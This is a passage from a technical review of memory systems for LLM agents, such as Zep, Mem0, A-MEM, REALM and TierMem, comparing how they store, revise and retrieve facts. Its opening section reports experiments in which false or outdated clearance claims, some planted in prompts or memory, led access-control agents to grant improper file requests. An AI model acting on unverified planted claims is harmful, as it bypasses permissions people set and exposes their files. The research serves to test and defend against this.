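The wording of a memory affects how much weight the model gives it. Zhang and colleagues automatically searched for a prompt that would help GPT-5.4 cope with damaged lessons. The resulting prompt told the model to treat any strategy "only as a tentative hint", and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. Many remarks already include a similar warning, such as Priya's "might", and a rewrite can remove it.

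Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested what happens next. In his scenarios, an agent decides whether a user called Alice may open various files. It can grant a request, deny it or pass it to a human. There are four clearance levels (viewer, editor, admin and owner), and Alice is only a viewer. To see how the agent responds to different wordings, Kwon put a false claim that she is an admin directly into its prompt. The table shows how often each model granted a request it should have refused:

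| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stated as a fact | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| attributed to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
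| "recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The highest possible rate was 81%, because the other requests were either open to viewers or reserved for owners. When the claim sounded certain, the models granted everything an admin could open and mostly ignored where the claim came from. They granted fewer requests when the claim included "probably", though the weaker models often still granted them. "Reportedly" had almost no effect. In a closer look at that wording, Claude Sonnet noted in 18 of 19 cases that nobody had verified the clearance, but granted the request anyway.

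Kwon then tested two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, which use a model to extract facts from conversations. In his test sessions, someone mentions early on that Alice has become an admin. When the same session included a later message that she had lost the role, both products updated their memory and the agent granted no improper requests. When she lost the role outside the session, both products kept her promotion in memory, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

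This failure can happen without an attacker. The promotion was real and nothing in the record contradicted it, so the memory was faithful but out of date, not confabulated. Mem0's example dates the promotion to "around June 19, 2026", which a careful reader could use to judge the memory's age, although Kwon writes that the stored fact shows no trace of it. LangMem stored the promotion as having happened "last week", which becomes misleading within days.

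In another experiment, Kwon planted a single false sentence about Alice's promotion, trying five wordings, and checked how the products stored it. Both products rewrote every version as a plain statement about Alice, leaving out that a user had made the claim. Kwon describes this as a hedged remark turning into a confident fact, but the five sentences in his appendix contain no hedge. One reads "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday", and a summary that omits "FYI" loses very little doubt.

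His smaller test of Zep, which stores memories as a graph of facts, gives better evidence of lost doubt. When the input said someone was "probably" an admin, Zep did not record this as a flat fact in any of 12 cases. When the input said "rumor has it" that someone had been promoted, Zep recorded the promotion as a fact in 11 of 12. That kind of hedge had about an 8% chance of surviving even the first write, far below the 0.95 in the formula. Zep also kept the original message alongside the fact, so anyone who checked the message could still see the doubt.

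Kwon also changed the extraction prompt to require the model to preserve any hedge or attribution. Wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent passed more requests to a human. It still acted on statements that were confident and true. Labeling a confident memory "unverified" worked less reliably. An instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but it also made the agent pass every request to a human when the memory was correct.

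All of these scenarios are artificial, and Kwon doesn't estimate how often such errors happen in real use. His most effective remedy was a second source, a staff directory where the agent could look Alice up. With it, the three models he tested refused every improper request and still granted the legitimate ones, though he designed the directory to be always right. An event record could give Priya's assistant some of the same protection by showing that a stored fact began as a rumour, but it couldn't reveal a change that nobody told the assistant about.

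## Memory graphs that revise older entries

When a model rewrites a whole list of lessons, it can damage entries unrelated to the latest events. A *memory graph* reduces this risk by dividing memory into small pieces that software can change one at a time. Its *nodes* represent things like people, places or single messages, and its *edges* connect them. For example, "Priya – may move to – Lisbon" is an edge between the nodes "Priya" and "Lisbon". This edge is a derived memory, because a model chose the nodes and the words between them.

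Revising an entry can change its weight, its interpretation or its content. For example, e1 reads "I might move to Lisbon if the job comes through." Software changes its *weight* by making it easier or harder to retrieve. A model changes its *interpretation* by tagging it "abandoned plans" or linking it to another message, without changing the words. Replacing the words with "Priya is staying in Berlin" changes its *content*. Only a change of content destroys evidence, but any of these changes can change the assistant's answer.

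### A-MEM and the reinterpretation of old notes

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory modelled on the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping short, cross-referenced notes. Each note contains the original message and its time. A model adds keywords, tags and a one-sentence description of the context. Software then computes an embedding from the message, keywords, tags and description. Each note also has a list of links to other notes.

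When a new note arrives, the software finds the existing notes with the most similar embeddings. The model reads them and decides which ones to link to the new note. It may then rewrite the descriptions and tags of any of these existing notes in light of the new one. The revised text replaces the old text, but the prompt contains no instruction to change the original messages.

Suppose the note for e1 first describes it as "Priya is considering a job in Lisbon". When e5 arrives, the model might change this to "a plan that Priya dropped when the job fell through". This would be useful, since a question about her abandoned plans would now be more likely to bring up e1. A week later, e6 might lead the model to describe e1 as "an early step towards Priya's life in Portugal". The message still includes its "might" and "if", so an auditor can see that the new description goes too far. But the earlier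 descriptions are gone, so the auditor can't see how the assistant interpreted e1 when it gave its earlier answers.

The first description can already add things that the message doesn't contain, because the prompt for new notes includes a request for the "intended audience/purpose". In one of the paper's examples, Dave tells a friend that he has taken up photography, and the model adds that he is trying to engage a friend in conversation about personal experiences. The addition is harmless here, but requesting a purpose for every message encourages the kind of guess that produced the "because" in Priya's memory.

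### Zep and the two times of a fact

Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, present a commercial memory service and Graphiti, the open-source engine behind it. The graph has three layers:

- *Episodes* are the raw messages, texts or structured data.
- *Entities* are things like Priya and Lisbon, joined by edges that each state a fact.
- *Communities* are clusters of closely connected entities, each with a summary written by a model.

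Graphiti keeps pointers in both directions between episodes and the edges derived from them, so a program can look up the message behind a fact or all the facts that came from a message. The researchers didn't test these pointers in their experiments, but Zep's documentation page *Context Graph overview* still lists source episodes as part of the graph.

A model reads each message along with the previous four and lists the entities. Software searches for existing entities with similar names or summaries, and the model decides whether any of them is the same entity. The model then extracts facts that connect pairs of entities and checks whether an edge between the same pair already records each fact.

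Every edge in Graphiti has four timestamps. Two record when the fact was true, and two record when the system treated it as current. Unlike LEDGER, Graphiti tries to work out the first two from the message.

Suppose Graphiti turned e1 into the edge "Priya may move to Lisbon if she gets the job". Suppose also that e5, written on 2 April, had mentioned that the employer turned her down on 28 March. The model compares the new edge about the lost job with related edges. If it notices the conflict, software closes the old edge by setting the end of its period to the start of the new edge's:

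| Timestamps on the old edge | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| when the move was a possibility | 3 March | 28 March |
| when the system treated it as one | 3 March | 2 April |

The old edge keeps its text and its pointer to e1. If the assistant asked about the move on 30 March, an auditor could see that the assistant's information was already out of date but that Priya hadn't yet told it so, which a single date couldn't show.

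Some of these dates are more precise than the evidence supports. If a message states a fact in the present tense, the prompt instructs the model to use the message's date as the start. "I live in Berlin", written on 3 March, would be recorded as valid from 3 March even if Priya had lived there for ten years. The prompt also instructs the model to convert a bare year to 1 January of that year.

The bigger weakness is that a model has to notice the conflict. e5 is about the job and doesn't mention moving, so only the "if" in e1 connects the job to the move. If the model had dropped that condition at the first write and stored only "Priya is moving to Lisbon", it might not have closed that edge when the job fell through.

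Graphiti also gives priority to newer information in all cases, and the paper mentions no rule that ranks the user's statements above the assistant's. If the assistant had asked about "your move to Lisbon" after 2 April, the model could have extracted the move as a new fact and closed the edge that recorded the lost job.

*Fortunate Recall* (2026) tested how often Graphiti returns outdated facts. The unmodified version did so in 18% of 516 cases, and in 43% of the 44 cases where a fact had gone through several versions. The paper's modified version reduced these rates to 8% and 20%. A team testing its own improvement may choose cases that favor it, but the baseline results suggest that timestamps alone don't keep old facts out of answers.

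One possible reason, according to *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026), is that Zep ignores time when it searches. The search results include each fact's dates, but the answering model has to work out which facts are current. Zep's own test results suggest smaller models struggle with this. On questions about information that had changed, GPT-4o's score rose from 78.2% with the full history to 83.3% with Zep, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini's fell from 76.9% to 74.4%.

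### Mem0's four operations

Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe two versions of the memory system that did poorly on LEDGER's questions about the past. In the basic version, a model extracts facts from the latest pair of messages, using ten earlier messages and a summary of the whole conversation for context. Software retrieves the ten stored memories most similar to each fact. The model then chooses one of four operations:

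- add the fact as a new memory;
- update an existing memory with it;
- delete a memory that it contradicts;
- change nothing.

Suppose the store contains "Priya may move to Lisbon for a job" when e5 arrives. An update could produce "Priya considered moving to Lisbon, but the job fell through", which is short, accurate and probably all the assistant needs. If the model deletes the memory instead, the assistant can no longer explain why it asked about Lisbon in March. Either way, the old wording is lost. The paper's description of the method doesn't mention a pointer from a memory to its messages, so an auditor could reach e1 only if someone had kept a separate event record.

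The summary used for context can also pass on errors. If it includes the claim that Priya is moving, the model may connect e6 to the move and store "Priya is learning Portuguese for her move".

The graph version also extracts entities and relations, and marks contradicted edges as invalid instead of deleting them. The edge from Priya to Lisbon would therefore remain in the graph after e5. But Chhikara and colleagues don't describe separate times for when a fact held and when the system learned it, so the closed edge would be less informative than Zep's. They also have the model extract relations that a conversation implies as well as those people state. Some of these inferences will be legitimate, but an edge such as "wants to leave because of" looks the same whether the user stated it or the model guessed it.

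### Errors that come with a graph

Sheverev and colleagues write that many errors in graph memories now come from extracting the entities, not from searching the graph. A typical error is merging two people into one. Suppose Priya has a colleague in Berlin and a friend in Lisbon, both called Ana. If Graphiti's model merges them, "Ana lives in Berlin" and "Ana lives in Lisbon" contradict each other, and the software closes the older edge. The graph then shows one woman who moved from Berlin to Lisbon.

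An auditor could easily miss this, because each edge has a message that supports it. The error is assuming that both messages are about the same Ana. When Graphiti merges entities, it also writes a new name and summary, which can mix details from both people. The original episodes contain enough evidence to separate the two people again, but the paper doesn't describe how to do this.

The opposite error, creating two nodes for one person, can leave an outdated fact marked as current because the correction is attached to the other node. Mem0's graph version reuses an existing node if its embedding is similar enough to the new entity's. Lowering the similarity threshold reduces duplicates but causes more false merges.

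A wrong edge can do more damage than a wrong sentence in a single answer because the assistant may reuse the edge in many answers. If the graph contains "Priya wants to leave Berlin because of the winters", it could influence answers about her lease, her holidays and her job search. Zep also stores the assistant's messages as episodes, and one of its optional ranking methods favours facts that come up often in a conversation. The assistant could therefore raise the edge's ranking by repeating the claim, even if Priya never repeated it herself.

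A community summary can become outdated when the facts it summarises change. Zep updates a community's summary when a new entity joins, but Rasmussen and colleagues don't mention an update when an edge closes. They acknowledge that communities gradually diverge from what a full recalculation would produce, so they need periodic refreshes. Until then, a summary could still mention Priya's planned move after e5 had closed the edge. Search results make this worse because they include dates for facts but not for community summaries.

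Converting messages into edges also loses their wording. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Graphiti on 385 difficult cases about replacing and forgetting facts. Graphiti passed 24% of the cases involving time qualifiers and 13% of those where a paraphrase replaced an earlier fact. Stores that kept the raw text scored 82–100% in most categories. The test checked for particular wordings, so an accurate paraphrase could fail, and it searched only the model-written edges, not the episodes behind them. The low scores are therefore a reason to search both edges and episodes, but they don't show that Graphiti had lost the information.

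### Did revising notes and adding graphs help?

Both *A-MEM* and *Mem0* report ablations (tests with parts of a system removed) on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. For *A-MEM*, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and measured F1, which scores from 0 to 100 how well the words of an answer match those of a reference answer. On the questions they call multi-hop, which combine facts from several sessions, A-MEM scored 24.6 without links or revisions, 31.2 with links only, and 45.9 with both.

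The category labels are unreliable, though. Chhikara and colleagues reprint the figure of 45.9 under "temporal", meaning questions about time. A third set of labels appears in the work of Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents*, which introduces a graph memory called REALM. The overall scores in the Mem0 and REALM papers are weighted averages of four category scores, so one can work backwards to each category's share of the questions. Matching the categories by share, and A-MEM's by its reprinted scores, gives this picture:

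| Share of questions | Label in the REALM paper | A-MEM: label and effect of revising notes (F1) | Mem0: label and effect of adding the graph (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | single-hop | open domain, +5.5 | open domain, +2.8 |
| 21% | temporal | multi-hop, +14.6 | temporal, +2.6 |
| 18% | multi-hop | single-hop, +5.7 | single-hop, −1.4 |
| 6% | open domain | temporal, +2.0 | multi-hop, −4.0 |

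The REALM paper's category labels seem the most plausible. Most systems score highest on the largest category, as expected if its questions need only one fact. The second category is almost certainly about time, because ChatGPT's built-in memory, which had mostly failed to store dates, scored 22% on it and at least 43% on the others. Revising old notes therefore seems to have helped A-MEM most with questions about time, and to have added about six points on multi-hop questions.

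Other features of the A-MEM ablation make it hard to interpret. The retrieval formula ranks notes by similarity and doesn't include links, so it's unclear how links alone could raise scores as much as they did. The version without links or revisions was also a weak baseline. In four of five categories, it did worse than GPT-4o-mini with the full conversation and no memory system. Chhikara and colleagues reran the complete system and got 35.4 instead of 45.9. Neither team tested whether the revised descriptions were faithful to the messages, or whether keeping the old descriptions next to the new ones would have worked as well.

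In tests using GPT-4o-mini, with a language model as judge, Mem0's graph version scored 68.4% overall and the basic version scored 66.9%. The graph version did worse on multi-hop questions under either set of labels, although graphs are supposed to help connect facts. It also gave the answering model about twice as much text (3,616 tokens instead of 1,764), which could account for some or all of the overall gain. The model scored 72.9% when given the entire conversation, but the slowest 5% of answers took at least 17 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for the graph version and 1.4 for the basic one.

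Zep has no ablation of its graph, so its results don't show how much the graph contributed. Rasmussen and colleagues, who work for Zep, tested the system in December 2024 and January 2025 on LongMemEval, whose histories average about 115,000 tokens. With GPT-4o as the judge, Zep raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 55.4% with the full history to 63.8%, and GPT-4o's from 60.2% to 71.2%. But GPT-4o's score fell from 94.6% to 80.4% on questions about what the assistant had said earlier. These results came from facts and entity summaries alone, so they don't test the graph's communities.

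### When vendors test each other

Chhikara and colleagues, who work for Mem0, compared their product with Zep's. They claim in the abstract that Mem0 outperforms all existing memory systems in all four categories, but in their table Zep has the best score in the largest category, 76.6% compared with 75.7% for Mem0's graph version.

Song and colleagues tested several of the same systems a year later, also with GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, and got quite different results:

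| System | Tested by Mem0's team (2025) | Tested by REALM's team (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 48.4% | 56.6% |
| Zep | 66.0% | 59.2% |
| Mem0, basic version | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Mem0 with graph | 68.4% | not tested |
| REALM | did not exist | 76.0% |

Zep's lead over A-MEM was nearly 18 points in one comparison and less than 3 in the other. In both, the team's own system beat its rivals. This can happen without cheating, because a team knows its own system best, and small choices about prompts, search settings and the judge can easily shift scores by several points. A gap of two or three points in a vendor's paper is therefore a poor reason to choose one of these systems over another.

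Products with the same name can also differ. *Time is Not a Label* (2026) tested the open-source Graphiti, while *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) tested the paid Zep service. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark, treats Mem0's two versions as separate systems. It retrieved 50 memories for the basic version and 30 memories plus graph relations for the graph version, so any difference between their scores would reflect the number of memories as well as the graph.

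### Changing a memory because someone used it

The designs described so far revise old entries when new information arrives. Some 2026 systems also revise them after retrieval, an idea borrowed from the neuroscience theory of *reconsolidation*. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey that compares human and agent memory, says the theory holds that recalling a memory makes it temporarily changeable. The brain may then strengthen, weaken or update the memory, and can also store mistakes made during recall.

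REALM applies this to the edges of a graph. After answering a question, a model looks at the entries it used and can add an edge between two of them, strengthen an edge or weaken one. Each edge has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which affects how likely the software is to follow it. If the model strengthens an edge with confidence *c*, the new weight is

*w* + *c*(1 − *w*)

With a confidence of 0.6, strengthening an edge three times raises its weight from 0.5 to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. Weakening moves the weight towards a fixed minimum in the same way.

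Song and colleagues emphasise that this leaves the content of memories alone, but when the model adds an edge, it also labels the edge as logical, causal, hierarchical or associative. Suppose Priya asks why she once wanted to leave Berlin. The search retrieves e1 and e2, and the model uses both in its answer and adds a causal edge from the winters to the move. Both messages are still verbatim, but the graph now includes the confabulated "because". The next time the edge helps to produce a fluent answer, the model may strengthen it. Song and colleagues call *w* a confidence weight, but a high value may show only that the assistant has often found the edge useful.

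Causal edges also seem to have an outsized influence on answers. Their share of the edges REALM retrieved was 13 percentage points higher than their share of the graph. This makes sense if causal links help answer questions, but it also means that a wrong causal link could do more harm than a vague association.

In an ablation with GPT-4o-mini, reconsolidation raised REALM's score from 73.96% to 75.97% on LoCoMo and from 62.98% to 65.11% on LongMemEval. Judging from the percentages, REALM answered 31 more questions correctly out of 1,540 on LoCoMo and 10 more out of 470 on LongMemEval. The largest gain on LongMemEval, 6.7 points on questions about preferences, amounts to 2 questions out of 30. LoCoMo scores stayed about the same when the questions were shuffled, so the gain there doesn't seem to depend on a favorable question order.

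Most of REALM's lead over other systems does not come from reconsolidation. Without it, REALM still scored about five points higher than the next-best system on LoCoMo. On LongMemEval, REALM led Zep by only 1.3 points, and that comparison is doubtful. Song and colleagues say they used the same judge for all systems, but Zep's scores in their table match those in Zep's own paper, where the judge was GPT-4o rather than GPT-4o-mini.

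*ZenBrain* (2026) describes a system that can change a memory after retrieving it. The system calculates a *prediction error*, a measure of how far new information departs from the retrieved memory. Below 0.1, it treats the memory as confirmed. Between 0.1 and 0.3, it edits part of the memory, and between 0.3 and 0.7, it integrates the new information. At 0.7 or above, it stores a new episode instead. The difference between "might move" and "is moving" could easily fall between 0.1 and 0.7, where the system alters the existing memory.

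To guard against this, the design includes thresholds to protect stable memories, a log that is supposed to keep the original version, and a rollback function. But the paper discloses that none of them work in the current software. The update code never reads the thresholds. The log tries to write to database columns that don't exist, so it stores no events, and the rollback marks an event as undone but "restores nothing". This disclosure is useful because a user would probably assume from the design that the original versions were safe. Anyone who runs a memory like this should change an entry, try to restore it and compare the result with the original before storing real data in the system.

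## Answering from derived memories or from the record

A model has to turn whatever an agent has stored into an answer, and it can add false details at this step even if every stored entry is correct. Isabella's invented election announcement in Smallville may have come from this step.

### How a correct memory can produce a false answer

Suppose Priya's assistant has two accurate memories about Lisbon:

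- In March, Priya was considering a move to Lisbon, depending on a job.
- On 2 April, Priya said that the Lisbon job had fallen through.

In June she asks, "Why didn't I take that job in Lisbon?" The software finds both memories and copies them into the model's input. The model answers, "The company withdrew its offer on 2 April."

No trace mentions an offer or a decision by the company. The question implied an offer, and companies sometimes withdraw offers, so the model filled in a plausible ending from general knowledge. It also gave the day Priya mentioned the news as the day it happened. Opening the record wouldn't fill these gaps, because e5 contains no more detail than the memory does. The right answer is that Priya never said why.

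Some prompts encourage such guesses. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) tell the answering model to say if the memories don't contain enough information, "but still try your best". Guessing makes sense in a benchmark, where it may earn a point, but it's risky in a personal assistant. They found that answers contradicted the retrieved memories on only 0.4–1.4% of questions. But the story about the company doesn't contradict either memory, so a count like this would miss it.

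### Three ways to answer

Suppose Priya also asks, "Had I definitely decided to move?" A summary of her March messages reads, "Priya planned to move to Lisbon for a job."

With *raw retrieval*, software searches the messages themselves and copies e1, e3 and e5 into the model's input. The input then includes the "might" and the "if" in e1, so the model can answer no. It also includes the assistant's question about "your move to Lisbon", which could mislead the model if the software leaves out who wrote it.

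With *derived retrieval*, software searches the summaries and copies only the sentence above. This takes far fewer tokens, but the word "planned" could easily lead the model to answer yes.

With *tiered retrieval*, software searches the summaries first, and a model judges whether they contain enough to answer the question. If not, the software follows the provenance pointer to e1. This works if the model detects that "planned" doesn't settle how firm the plan was.

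### What LoCoMo and LongMemEval test

Most comparisons of these approaches use the same two benchmarks. LoCoMo has ten conversations between two speakers, which models generated and people checked. Estimates of their average length range from 16,000 to 26,000 tokens, so each fits easily into a current context window. Of the 1,986 questions, 841 need one fact, 282 combine several, 321 are about time, 96 are open-ended, and 446 are trick questions that a system should decline to answer. The first four counts confirm the category labels in the REALM paper.

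Many studies leave out the trick questions, which have no answer in the record, although they are the simplest test of whether a system will invent an answer. Grading is also lenient. Under a widely used prompt, the judging model must be "generous" and accept any answer that touches on the same topic as the reference answer. If the reference answer were "The job fell through", the judge would probably accept the story about the company.

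LongMemEval-S, the version of LongMemEval used in most of these studies, has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 115,000 tokens. For 30 of the questions, the history doesn't contain the answer. Both benchmarks mainly test recall. According to Sheverev and colleagues, systems with near-perfect recall scores can drop to 40–60% when an agent has to use the same facts in a task such as navigating a website.

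### Raw passages compared with facts and summaries

The cleanest comparison comes from An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*. One version of the system stored conversations as overlapping passages of 512 characters. The other had GPT-4o-mini extract facts, decisions, events and similar items, each with a supporting quotation. The search method, the answering model (GPT-4o) and the judge stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to compare passages of three turns, extracted facts and session summaries, with three search methods:

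| Test | Raw passages | Extracted facts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| An, LoCoMo | 43.9% | 28.0% | not tested |
| An, LongMemEval-S | 67.4% | 45.4% | not tested |
| Yuan and colleagues, LoCoMo, search by meaning | 77.9% | 72.2% | 70.1% |
| Yuan and colleagues, LoCoMo, search by keyword | 59.2% | 49.4% | 62.7% |
| Yuan and colleagues, LoCoMo, both searches, then a model picks the best results | 81.1% | 77.3% | 73.3% |

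The two sets of LoCoMo scores aren't comparable, partly because An's figures leave out the 841 single-fact questions, which are usually the easiest.

Extracted facts are shorter than passages, so An also tried giving the model up to 60 of them to match the amount of text. This raised the LoCoMo score only to 29.2%. In a related test, An stored the original sentences one at a time and estimated that the smaller pieces explained 6.6 points of a 16.3-point gap, which leaves about ten points for details the extractor lost or changed. Adding the facts to the raw passages didn't help either; the score was 42.5%.

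Extraction did much better when the conversations contained the types of facts the extractor looked for. An wrote such facts into invented conversations, then asked questions that combined two or three of them. The system answered 81% of these questions correctly with extracted facts and about 25% with raw passages. So extraction may be a good choice if designers know in advance what users will ask.

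Raw passages cost 65% more per question but led to more correct answers, so the cost per correct answer was similar, at 1.25 cents compared with 1.19. More seriously, the system was worse at declining unanswerable questions when it had raw passages. The extra text may give a model more material for a plausible guess.

Yuan and colleagues always retrieved five entries, whatever their length. Five raw passages contain fifteen turns, while five facts may be only five sentences, so the raw version probably had the advantage of more text. They conclude that the form of storage changes accuracy by only 3 to 8 points, but their results show a gap of 13 points with keyword search. They also conclude that search matters more than storage. Average accuracy did rise from 57.1% with keyword search to 77.2% with the combined method, but their failure analysis counts a detail missing from the store as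 a search failure, so it doesn't measure how often the writing step lost something.

The amount of text retrieved can determine which memory system scores best. Sheverev and colleagues first found that Graphiti clearly won on questions about 81 AI research papers, but it returned up to 2.6 million characters per question. When each system was limited to about 30,000 characters, Graphiti's graph output came last with 5.27 out of 10. Simple search over raw passages scored 7.25 and Mem0 6.97, a difference too small for the judge to measure reliably. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), a LoCoMo study with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, also found that removing the original records made some questions unanswerable because the summaries lacked the information.

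### How TierMem decides when to open the log

If raw text is usually more accurate but takes more tokens, an agent could open it only when necessary. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, built a system called TierMem to do this:

1. Software stores the conversation in pages of about 1,000 tokens, with the time and speaker of each message, and never changes them.
2. When a page is full, a model summarises it, and software links the summary to the page.
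3. When a question arrives, software retrieves the most similar summaries. A small model called the *router* reads them and decides whether to answer or open the log.
4. If the router chooses the log, software opens the linked pages. A model extracts relevant facts, each with an exact quotation, and ordinary code looks for the quotation in the pages to record its source.
5. A model decides whether these facts are enough. If not, it can search the summaries and pages again, for up to three rounds.
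6. A model writes the answer from the facts it has collected.

If the code can't find a quotation in step 4, it matches on shared keywords instead, so the page a pointer refers to may not contain the quotation.

The router's prompt contains the escalation rule. The router should answer from the summaries if it can point to a snippet that states the answer. It should open the log if the summaries are ambiguous or contradictory, or if the question calls for a complete list and the summaries clearly don't have one.

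To train the router, Zhu and colleagues answered each training question from the summaries and from the log. They labelled a question "answer" if a judge found explicit support in the summaries, and "open the log" if the judge found none but the log led to a correct answer. The router first learned to imitate GPT-5's decisions, using only those that matched these labels. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, which deducted 1.5 points for a wrong decision, 0.1 for any use of the log and a further 0.4 if that use was unnecessary.

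### What opening the log adds

Zhu and colleagues compared the router with two fixed policies, using GPT-4.1-mini for the rest of the system:

| Policy | LoCoMo: correct | Input tokens | Seconds | LongMemEval: correct | Input tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 | 67.8% | 380 | 5.4 |
| Router | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 | 75.2% | 4,895 | 10.0 |
| Always the log | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 | 80.8% | 7,298 | 13.6 |

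The router recovered about four-fifths of the accuracy that summaries lost on LoCoMo, and a little over half on LongMemEval. The paper reports using 54.1% fewer tokens on LoCoMo, but this figure excludes the tokens the router itself reads. With those included, the reduction is 46% on LoCoMo and 33% on LongMemEval.

The router opened the log for 601 of the 1,540 LoCoMo questions. Zhu and colleagues answered these questions both from the summary and from the log. Using the log corrected 170 answers and made 26 correct ones wrong. It made no difference to the other 405, of which 313 were right either way. The router therefore often opened the log unnecessarily, which wastes tokens but does little harm. Trusting an inadequate summary is worse, and the paper's counts of that mistake range from 20 to 148, depending on the analysis.

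The links between summaries and pages made little difference to accuracy. Without them, TierMem had to search the whole log and scored 83.6% instead of 85.1%. On questions where both versions opened the log, the linked version did better on 31 and worse on 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Such links may be more useful to an auditor than to the answering model.

TierMem can also add the facts it finds in the log to its summaries. Over three passes through the same questions, the number it answered from summaries alone rose from 932 to 1,245, and token use fell by 39%. Accuracy barely changed. A real user would ask new questions, so token use would probably fall less. Zhu and colleagues call these facts "verified", but the verification prompt has slots only for the question and the candidate facts. Unless the facts include their quotations, the checking model has nothing to compare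 them with.

### Which questions need the original words

The LongMemEval results by question type show where the summaries fell short:

| Question type | Number | Summaries only | Router | Always the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user said | 70 | 90.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% |
| What the assistant said | 56 | 85.7% | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Preferences | 30 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Several sessions combined | 133 | 54.9% | 69.2% | 75.2% |
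| Facts that changed | 78 | 75.6% | 74.4% | 84.6% |
| Time | 133 | 51.9% | 60.2% | 66.2% |

The log helped most with questions that combined several sessions or involved time. Its advantage in combining sessions is somewhat surprising, since summaries might be expected to do that well. The version that always used the log could search up to three times and read nearly 20 times as much text, and the extra searches probably account for some of its lead.

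For facts that changed, the router answered 58 questions correctly, one fewer than summaries alone, while the log version answered 66 correctly. An outdated summary can contain an explicit answer, in which case the router looks no further. The same would happen with a confabulation. If Priya asked when she was moving, the router would follow its rule and answer "in May" from the faulty memory of 9 April. TierMem guards against omissions in summaries but offers little protection against false statements in them.

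Other derived memories have different strengths. In *LYCHEEMEMORY V2*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on LongMemEval-S with GPT-4.1-mini. On questions about what the assistant had said, Mem0 scored 50% and LightMem, another system that extracts facts, scored 23%. Simple search over raw text scored 82%, and a model that read the full history scored 100%. The extractors' low scores are unsurprising because such systems tend to look for facts about the user. On questions about preferences, MemoryOS, which keeps a profile of the user, answered all 30 correctly, while the model with the full history answered 17 correctly.

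### Searching both at once

LycheeMemory V2 searches derived records and raw turns together, so it needs no step to choose between summaries and the log. It divides a conversation into single-topic segments, which average 5.8 turns on LoCoMo. A model then turns each segment into separate statements, recording their type, people, topics and dates, with links to the original turns. For each question, a model plans what to look for, and software searches the statements, several indexes and the raw turns.

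With GPT-4.1-mini, LycheeMemory scored 89.2% on LoCoMo and 92.2% on LongMemEval-S, the best results in Li and colleagues' comparison. Replacing the separate statements with summaries reduced its LoCoMo score to 80.8%, and its score on questions about time from 86.6% to 73.8%. Searching only the statements, without the raw turns or indexes, gave 81.8%. Li and colleagues removed the raw turns and indexes together, so their test doesn't isolate the contribution of the raw turns.

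They also didn't test LycheeMemory with raw turns alone, and their simple raw-text baseline seems weak. It scored 54% on LoCoMo, while Yuan and colleagues got 78% from a similarly simple search on the same 1,540 questions. The two tests used different models, but a stronger baseline would probably have narrowed LycheeMemory's lead. The way LycheeMemory combines and ranks its search results mattered more than any other part tested, and without it the score fell to 66.6%.

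### Listing the evidence before resolving conflicts

A model that has the right passages in its input still has to select which one to answer from. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) tested this step on FactConsolidation, a set of questions about long lists of numbered facts. Later facts contradict earlier ones, and the prompt includes the rule that higher numbers are newer. The newer facts are deliberately false in the real world, so a model that answers from general knowledge will answer incorrectly.

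In the direct version, GPT-4o-mini read ten retrieved facts and answered in one step. In the separated version, it first listed every fact that matched the question, without choosing between them, and ordinary code then picked the one with the highest number. Average accuracy rose from 67.2% to 78.0%. With the longest list, about 262,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

When the model, instead of code, made the final choice from the model's own list, it averaged 76.0% and also reached 82% on the longest list. So the model could compare numbers well enough once it had set out the evidence. Some of the gain may come from a difference in settings, because the direct version was also set to produce more random output.

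Separating the steps fixed some errors but introduced others. Out of 400 trials, only the separated version was right in 85, and only the direct version was right in 42. The new errors came partly from a strict extraction step that rejected valid facts. Of the roughly 30 remaining errors that Reddy and Challaram examined, half involved the wrong subject or a misread relation, and about a tenth fell into a category that includes interference from real-world knowledge.

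For Priya's question "Is the Lisbon move still on?", the list might look like this:

| Date | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Priya | might move if the job comes through |
| 10 March | assistant | asks about "your move to Lisbon" |
| 2 April | Priya | the job fell through |

A rule that picks the newest entry gives the right answer here, but it also needs to rank sources, as LEDGER does, or a later question from the assistant could override what Priya said. The rule would also fail if Priya asked what she had been planning in March. On 45 LongMemEval questions about changed facts, the separated version got 26 right and the direct version got 29. The separated version's losses included a question about an earlier state, one about a period of time, and three yes-or-no questions where it returned the right fact without the word the grader expected. An agent would need different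 rules for different kinds of question. Still, software can log the list of evidence, which would let an auditor see what the system had considered and rejected.

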